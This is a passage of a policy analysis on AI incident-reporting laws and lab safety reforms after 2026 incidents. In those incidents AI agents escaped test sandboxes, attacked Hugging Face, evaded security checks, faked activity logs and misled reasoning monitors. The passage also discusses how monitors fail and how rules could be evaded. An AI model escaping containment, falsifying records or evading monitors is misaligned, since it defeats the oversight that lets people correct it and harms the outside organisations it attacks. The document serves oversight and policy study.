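Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so only the rule on deception could have created a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each of the rule's conditions in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack had caused limited financial harm and came nowhere near causing mass injury.

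More evidence of deception had emerged by the end of August. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Whether the incident met the condition about catastrophic risk is still debatable. The agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But someone would also have to show that the attack revealed a greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a company assessing its own incident could reasonably conclude that it did not.

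California's AI law excludes evaluations only from its rule on deception, and only when they are designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives this exclusion as another reason for OpenAI's exemption, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's evaluation, which tested whether its models could hack.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's incident did not meet the law's threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed their incidents voluntarily. Snow spoke before the evidence about evasion came out, but the office later defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended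 to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The break-ins from Irregular's test environments are easier to classify under the rule on deception. The internet connection was already open, so the models did not have to defeat any control to use it, and nobody was monitoring them live. A model can only subvert controls or monitoring that exist, so the rule perversely makes a developer that leaves them out less likely to have a reportable incident.

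### Alex Bores's complaint about New York

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions as California, though an earlier version did not. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

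After the Hugging Face attack, Bores wrote that the bill the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose it, while the final law "allows companies to hide events like this". He blamed the change on lobbying by OpenAI and others. He wrote that OpenAI had chosen to disclose the attack, but that the law should require disclosure.

Bores is probably right about the final version, although the rule on deception makes it less certain than he suggests. The final law could not have applied in July anyway, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, similarly told Mission Local that SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Both men are defending their own bills, but each state did end up with a narrower law than its sponsor first proposed.

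### Who receives the report, and how soon?

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits. These start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois reporting deadlines in the table come from the Illinois Senate Democrats.

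| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same four | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
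| Illinois, from January 2027 | The same four | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Fines; the European Commission can also demand information or recall a model |
| SAFE (draft) | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, some near misses | SAFE and the affected organisations | Four business days for the first report to SAFE | None; voluntary |

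All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's ordinary deadline is also stricter than California's because it runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer can't wait for its investigation to finish.

In July, though, OpenAI told the public about the attack a day after linking it to its own agents. That would have met every deadline in the table, so slow reporting was not the problem. A short deadline also doesn't help when a developer discovers an incident late. Anthropic's earliest known break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and a deadline counted from discovery would not have started during that time.

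California and New York fine developers for failing to report an incident, not for having one, which is the approach the medical evidence favours. But the fines are small and apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

Neither state requires the developer to tell the organisation that its agent attacked. The reports are also exempt from public records laws. California will publish anonymous, aggregated information from them each year from January 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. A patient in Minnesota can look up how many events each hospital reported, but a company choosing an AI developer could not look up each developer's count in California.

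These laws require reports only from the company that trained the model. AISI and Irregular tested other companies' models, so neither would have had to file a report, even if an agent had injured someone.

### What goes in a report

California asks only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. OpenAI could have supplied all four without mentioning that staff had seen an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

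Arnold and Llerena list what a government would need to know to learn from such an attack, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, when the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what it would change before restarting. They want regulators to have the power to ask for these details and investigate. At present, a company that discloses voluntarily can limit what outsiders examine. Mission Local reports that the METR and Redwood researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been.

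Researchers were working on how to design AI incident reporting before the attacks. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices involved in designing a reporting system, starting with its policy goal. They define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which is much broader than the definition the three states adopted. Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that public information is rarely enough to explain an AI agent's failure, so companies should keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools for investigators. Gailmard and colleagues (2025) argue for adverse event reporting so that governments can learn about risks that appear only in real use.

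These aims are hard to achieve with a rule that requires a report only after someone is injured. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody can tell whether an incident involved deception or greater danger without the information the report is supposed to provide.

When Mission Local asked about the attacks, Newsom's office said that California's law can adapt. But the law's annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review can lead to changes in which companies the law covers, but it does not have to consider which incidents they must report. New York's regulators may have more freedom because they can make rules directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

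### Does European law reach a model that stays inside the company?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable kind, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These rules took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack less than two weeks earlier.

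A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on severity, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky. It says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

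The Next Web argues that these duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never went on sale, so the attack may fall outside the rules.

Parts of the Act support a broader reading. Recital 115, an explanatory passage, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model (European Union, 2024). Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that arise during development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The most natural reading of these passages together is that a company must consider how it develops the models it sells, but a model that never leaves the company is probably exempt.

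Even so, the Hugging Face attack might not be exempt, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI described the other model involved as "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already on the market. The Commission would then have to decide whether the damage to Hugging Face was serious enough, and whether Sol had caused it.

The takeover of the German wiki has tested the European rules. The Commission says that OpenAI filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to file. It may have done so only out of caution once the incident was public.

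### SAFE and the aviation model

Under the SAFE draft, members would report boundary violations, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's system, even without injury or proven harm. They would also report certain near misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face contributed to the draft.

A member first tells the affected organisations as soon as possible, and has at most 72 hours to warn customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publishes a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days. Within 90 days it provides an update on how it is fixing the problem. It must also preserve evidence such as prompts, records of what the agent did, and the permissions and credentials it had. Axios reports that SAFE would then look for failures that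 recur across companies and recommend shared controls.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts the draft, cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of the approach. That system is voluntary and confidential, and lets the industry learn from mistakes that might otherwise stay private. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software controlling an agent could serve as its "flight recorder", because it captures everything the agent does. NASA's system relies mainly on written accounts from pilots and other aviation staff. AI developers could have an advantage, because an agent's logs can show what it did without anyone having to remember it.

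SAFE has copied the aviation system's confidentiality but not its legal protection. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA can avoid some of the aviation regulator's penalties. SAFE offers its members no such "safe harbour", so a company that shares damaging details about an incident could still be sued or fined. The alliance hopes companies will take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been "very little pushback".

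In August 2026 SAFE was still a draft open for public comment. It is unclear whether the alliance has since adopted a final version.

Another reporting system, FLARE-AI, launched in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a way for anyone to report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system to every organisation that needs to know. It could help an outsider who notices an agent misbehaving, as researchers did on the German wiki, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when it launched.

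### Proposals for stronger duties

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported the current law only after Newsom signed it.

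This change would remove the need for injury and cover models that are not yet on the market. Reporting would still depend on something the agent did, so an open internet connection that no agent used would not count. OpenAI made the request in late August, when California's legislative session was almost over, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called for a broader law that makes companies publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it did.

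At the federal level, AI companies made voluntary commitments in an accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include checks on test environments, but they would not necessarily require companies to report when a control fails. Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from the SAFE reporting scheme, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in December. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent break-ins, but also to keep quiet about any that no one else had noticed.

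### One attack, six sets of rules

The next table applies each set of rules to the Hugging Face attack. For comparison, it also covers an evaluation run with safeguards off, in which the test machine mistakenly had an open internet connection that the agent never used. Both columns assume the rules were in force at the time.

| Rules | Hugging Face attack | Open connection, never used |
|---|---|---|
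| California | Probably no report; officials said none was due | No report |
| New York and Illinois | Probably no report, because the definitions are the same | No report |
| European Union | Unclear, because of the unreleased model and the level of harm | No report |
| SAFE (draft) | Report, if OpenAI was a member | Possibly, as a near miss |
| OpenAI's proposed change in California | Probably covered | Not covered |
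| Draft never-events entries | Report on the failure to stop after the June alert; the escape itself is excluded | Report |

The two voluntary routes would have produced the most information about the attack. OpenAI eventually published a detailed account, though no law required it to, and SAFE would have set a timetable for one. But a company that never joined SAFE and kept its incident private would probably have broken no American reporting law. State attorneys general can demand documents, as Alabama's did from OpenAI, but they first need to know about the incident.

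### The gap a never-events list would fill

A never-events list would add the most in the table's right-hand column. The existing laws define reportable events by harm, and OpenAI's proposal defines them by an agent's conduct. None of them is based on whether an operator started a dangerous test without a barrier that it could easily have had. SAFE might collect some of these cases as near misses, but it would not require an explanation of why the barrier was missing.

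The list would also have a different purpose from most incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena want reports to reveal what is new or unexpected, and suggest that some events may become less important to report once people understand them. A never event, by contrast, shows that somebody has not applied a known lesson. A reporting law that focused on surprises might stop covering open internet routes just as they became hardest to excuse.

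The list would not replace a reporting law for attacks on outsiders, since some of those attacks would not involve a listed event. A rule like SAFE's is better for those cases, and ideally it would be legally binding.

A developer could give a never-events list some legal force under existing law. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and a breach carries the same penalty of up to $1 million. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including models that get round oversight. A company could promise in its framework to test for internet access before every evaluation run with safeguards off, and to report any evaluation that started without the test. Breaking either promise could expose it to a fine. The company could later weaken the promises, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company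 might leave the list out of its framework to avoid the risk of a fine.

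## What have the labs changed since the incidents?

After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work, isolated their test environments more strictly, and began monitoring runs they had left unwatched. They did this without a never-events list. So far, most of the evidence that the changes work comes from the companies themselves, and OpenAI's new safeguards had mixed results when an agent got online in September.

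### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. It published the results on 30 July and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews, but it is unclear how many did. On 27 July, Anthropic had also told Irregular, a supplier it shared with OpenAI and Meta, about the open connection, and Irregular told both labs about break-ins by their models. AISI discovered its own incident separately, through a security alert, and reported it on 4 August.

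The disclosures also helped other developers. Anthropic's models had only used an open connection, but Anthropic strengthened its sandboxes too because OpenAI had described an escape through unknown flaws. It also built simulations based on the OpenAI and AISI incidents to test its models, and published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package so that others could analyse it. The short, confidential report that California's law requires would not have made any of this possible.

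Publicity did not prompt everyone to check, however, since AISI began its test with open internet access only days after OpenAI's announcement.

### Pausing tests and training

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

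We can't attribute all of the reforms to the attack, because OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

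The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent reached a public chatbot, and it is unclear whether the largest run has since gone ahead.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. In August, it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some training in higher-risk environments for several weeks. By then, the cyber evaluations and most of that training had resumed.

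### Removing routes and isolating runs

The table sorts the main measures by the hierarchy of controls. Neither company uses this ranking, so the placings are judgements.

| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removing vulnerable shared services | No internet connection by default in cyber evaluations |
| Substitution | Stored web content for work that needs it | None announced |
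| Engineering | Stronger sandboxes; two separate layers of network controls | Stronger sandboxes; a monitor that blocks actions |
| Administrative and behavioural | Deadlines for responding to alerts; a central incident process; changes to model training | Conditions for testing partners; clearer prompts; changes to model training |

OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a single vulnerable package server that gave them a route to the internet. In response, the company wants two separate sets of network controls around high-risk runs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, so that breaking through one is not enough to escape. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

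Anthropic's new standard for cyber evaluations allows only one outside connection, to the model itself. The keys for that connection must stay outside the test environment so that the agent cannot take them. Anthropic has also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and is asking unreleased models to try to break out of them, to fix the weaknesses they find.

Both companies already had some of these safeguards but had not applied them to the tests that went wrong. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that redirected about 150 product engineers and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It now says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning in its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face. The companies knew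 about the safeguards and had the means to use them, which strengthens the case that some of the failures were preventable.

Both standards allow exceptions. OpenAI can decide case by case to let some research runs fetch live web pages. Anthropic may allow internet access in an outside evaluation of an unreleased model after working with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its scope. In those cases, safety depends much more on monitoring.

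### Monitors that alert and monitors that block

OpenAI's new monitoring has several stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine what the agent did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose.

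OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. That is a substantial commitment, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to narrow the coverage later.

Detection is automated, but in August OpenAI relied on an administrative control for its response, with staff applying the 30-minute limit for serious alerts and pausing the run. It was still developing tools to shut down evaluations company-wide, and said that fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems were a long-term goal.

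Anthropic's live monitor acts without waiting for a person. If a model tries to escape, probes its surroundings aggressively or unexpectedly gets online, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts somebody. This engineering control could have stopped Mythos 5 before it published its malicious package.

Blocking is harder to use in training, because a model might learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic modified its training version to reduce that incentive. Some high-risk training environments had still not received an updated version at the end of August.

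### Rules for staff and testing partners

OpenAI's plan for a central incident process addresses its failure to pass on early warnings about the agents' message board. Under the protocol, unauthorised coordination between agents would trigger escalation. The protocol would also specify which teams must respond and who can pause a run, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

The process depends on staff following its rules. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

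Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before and during a test, partners should:

- verify that the environment has no internet access, unless the test requires it;
- have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that the task can be solved;
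- state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

The prompt must also phrase its limits as instructions, because a description such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone has left a connection open, while "You should not access the internet" still applies. The prompt is a weak barrier with either wording.

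The first practice would probably have exposed the fault at Irregular. But Anthropic's published conditions don't require partners to send it the results of each check, or require software to block a run that fails one, so a partner could agree to the practices and still forget the check.

Confirming that a task can be solved is a good way to remove one motive for escaping, but it may be impractical for the hardest tests. Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with two METR researchers, reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and it is often hard to tell which ones. A tester that excluded every doubtful task would lose some of the problems that best measure an advanced model's abilities.

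### Changing what models learn

Both companies are also trying to make models less likely to try to break out. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Anthropic had started looking for flawed training tasks before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including tasks that did not work and tasks that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms during the review.

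To test how much this matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that made cheating possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment suggests that fixing training tasks can reduce dangerous behaviour. However, another AI model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents.

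### The UK institute, Meta and Irregular

AISI's response included its new rule on justifying internet access, which is only an administrative control.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an outside testing company. Meta appears not to have published a detailed account of what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now checks its partners' environments before a test or monitors the runs itself.

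Irregular worked with Anthropic on its review, began its own investigation and promised a paper on safe testing. It is unclear whether Irregular has published the paper. Irregular's changes matter to the whole industry, since one fault in its environments affected three developers. Anthropic's new conditions should cover any future tests Irregular runs on unreleased Anthropic models with reduced safeguards, but they do not bind Irregular when it works for OpenAI or Meta.

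### What outsiders investigated

The outside report on the Hugging Face attack is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice. OpenAI gave them a broader set of records after they pointed out gaps in the first set. In all, they examined about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

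OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and its planned reforms were out of scope. It could also redact non-public information, although the investigators said their report noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The limits on scope therefore mattered more than the redactions. The report is useful evidence of how the agents behaved, but it does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

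The investigators acknowledged two other limitations. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and said this affected some of what they wrote and redacted. Hospitals' experience with penalties suggests that this worry is reasonable, though the investigators stood by their conclusions.

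METR's investigation of Anthropic has broader terms. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. METR appears not to have published its findings yet.

METR also wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the industry's worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

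### Assessors inside the companies

In October and November 2026, both companies announced that outside assessors would work with them before incidents occur. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument for continuing access, but access alone does not ensure that assessors look at the test environments.

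Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will investigate whether models try to subvert controls and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded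 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

Critics say OpenAI has offered less than it promised. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

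Redactions could limit what the public learns from Anthropic's arrangement too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors.

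This was still an improvement on the terms for an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. They also worked only from the company's internal risk report.

Evidence about containment should be easier to publish than evidence about research methods. A company can say whether a test machine was online, whether a monitor was running and how long a shutdown took, without revealing how it trains its models. But as announced, neither Apollo's pilot nor Transluce's focuses on checking whether test environments are sealed.

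### Is there evidence that the changes work?

OpenAI's technical report lists many unfinished measures under the heading "Changes made". The next table separates the measures the companies had put in place from those they were still developing, and gives the evidence for each.

| Measure | Status when last described | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network isolation | Partly in place in August | An agent got through a gap in September |
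| OpenAI's wider monitoring | In use, with coverage still growing in August | Flagged the September agent within 15 minutes but missed other attempts |
| OpenAI's automatic shutdown | On at least one training run by September; company-wide tools in development in August | Failed in September |
| OpenAI's incident process | In development in August | No published test |
| Anthropic's live blocking monitor | In use | Caught the behaviour in the company's own retrospective tests |
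| Anthropic's stronger sandboxes | In use for high-risk internal cyber tests | Company's own scan found no escapes but several misconfigurations |
| Anthropic's conditions for partners | In use | No published audit |

The September incident is the most informative test because nobody staged it. Detection was far faster than in July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after its agents began attacking Hugging Face and took another day to link it to the attack. But the shutdown failed, and the run continued well past the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for serious alerts.

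Both companies have also checked whether their new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but during its investigation the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. If the tested monitor included those improvements, the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of attack.

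In Anthropic's retrospective tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, but newer monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitors to treat the attack as having no real consequences. A monitor that checks network traffic would not have this weakness.

Agents can also interfere with the records that monitors read. Greenblatt and the METR researchers estimated that agents had faked some of their recorded commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. The examples they found were small and obvious, but more capable agents might hide their actions better.

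Anthropic's scan of its recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, which gives some reassurance about its sandboxes. The scan did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere, and Anthropic was still fixing them in August. The kind of error behind the Irregular incidents was therefore not confined to outside partners.

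Axios reported that researchers doubt better security alone will be enough as agents improve. But outsiders could already verify the most basic control, that there is no open route to the internet. Neither company appears to have published results from such an independent check.

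## Would a never-events list help or harm at AI labs?

A short list would probably help if each event led to disclosure, a halt and an outside investigation, with penalties only for developers that hid events. A list with fines for every event would probably do harm, because the easiest way for developers to report fewer events is to stop looking for them.

Nobody appears to have published a case for or against a never-events list at AI labs. The people and organisations named here were arguing about related questions, such as whether reporting should be compulsory. Arguments with no name attached are inferences from the medical evidence and the incidents of 2026.

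### Software can enforce the barriers

Many hospital safeguards depend on somebody remembering to check, which is why England is giving up the phrase "wholly preventable". In AI testing, software can check every machine for an internet connection and block the run if it finds one. Thallam argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) that the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. OpenAI accepts part of this. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, said that the company hadn't expected models to improve so fast, but that it could also change things internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

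Three US agencies now recommend controls of this kind. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to limit agents to a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, and to build systems that enforce the rules automatically. The guidance is voluntary. A never-events list could turn a few of its recommendations into pass-or-fail tests for developers.

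The main difficulty is that agents, unlike hospital equipment, search for gaps. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers, tried to attack its database and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that the agents recognised the copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back twice. The redirect was a kind of engineering barrier, but it failed as soon as the agents noticed it.

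A list can partly avoid this problem by naming the missing barrier instead of the escape, as the draft entry on open routes does. Starting a hacking test without checking for an open connection will be a preventable mistake however capable agents become, but the definition of an adequate check will go out of date. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that fixed reporting criteria can become obsolete, and suggest regular reviews or "sunset clauses", which end a rule on a set date. Their example is California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data.

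An outdated entry could be worse than no entry, because a developer could pass last year's check and truthfully report no never events while its agents were escaping containment by a newer route.

### A yes-or-no trigger

Rules based on harm have led to arguments about whether anyone had to report an incident at all. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in American state law. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The Office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Nobody has to assess harm to establish that a test machine could reach a forbidden address.

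The American guidance does not require harm either. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not they affect outsiders. This definition covers far more than a short list would, but people could argue about "significant" and "implicit". It also requires an agent to act, so an open connection that no agent used could count only as a near miss.

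The drawback of a precise trigger is that developers can see exactly what they would have to relabel to avoid it. American hospitals appear to have relabelled some infections when payment depended on the label, and AI developers could do the same with containment failures. The table gives hypothetical examples of how they might evade the draft entries on open routes, missing monitors and runs that nobody stops.

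| Term in the rule | How a developer could get round it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Permitted" address | Authorise the address afterwards, or permit so many that the list means little | Compare dated copies of the list with network traffic |
| "Live monitoring" | Count a log that nobody reads | Trigger a harmless alert at night and time the response |
| "Safeguards-off evaluation" | Leave one weak filter on, or call the test research | Apply the rule to every run that involves hacking |
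| "Alert" | Make the monitor less sensitive, or dismiss alerts as false | Replay past incidents through the monitor and sample dismissed alerts |
| "One event per misconfiguration" | Report several unrelated faults as one | Inspect the fix for each environment |
| "Developer's model" | Have an outside tester run it and call the event the tester's | Hold the developer responsible wherever its unreleased models run |

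Relabelling could also be unintentional. Developers use AI models to review transcripts because there are too many for staff to read. If reports had been based only on runs flagged by the reasoning monitors that missed the Mythos 5 attack, they would have omitted the run that most concerns Anthropic.

Even so, evasion should be easier to catch at an AI lab than in a hospital. A doctor often can't tell afterwards when an infection began, but network records can show whether a request left a machine and received a reply. These records have to be kept out of the agent's reach, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their logs. In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends monitoring agents independently of their own logs and isolating them on the assumption that they are adversarial.

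### A minimum for boards and auditors

A short never-events list would give company boards specific failures to be responsible for. Directors who can't read millions of transcripts can still ask how many hacking tests started without a network check, and an auditor can verify the answer. At its December 2025 meeting on serious incidents, The Future Society heard support for making boards responsible for preventing major accidents.

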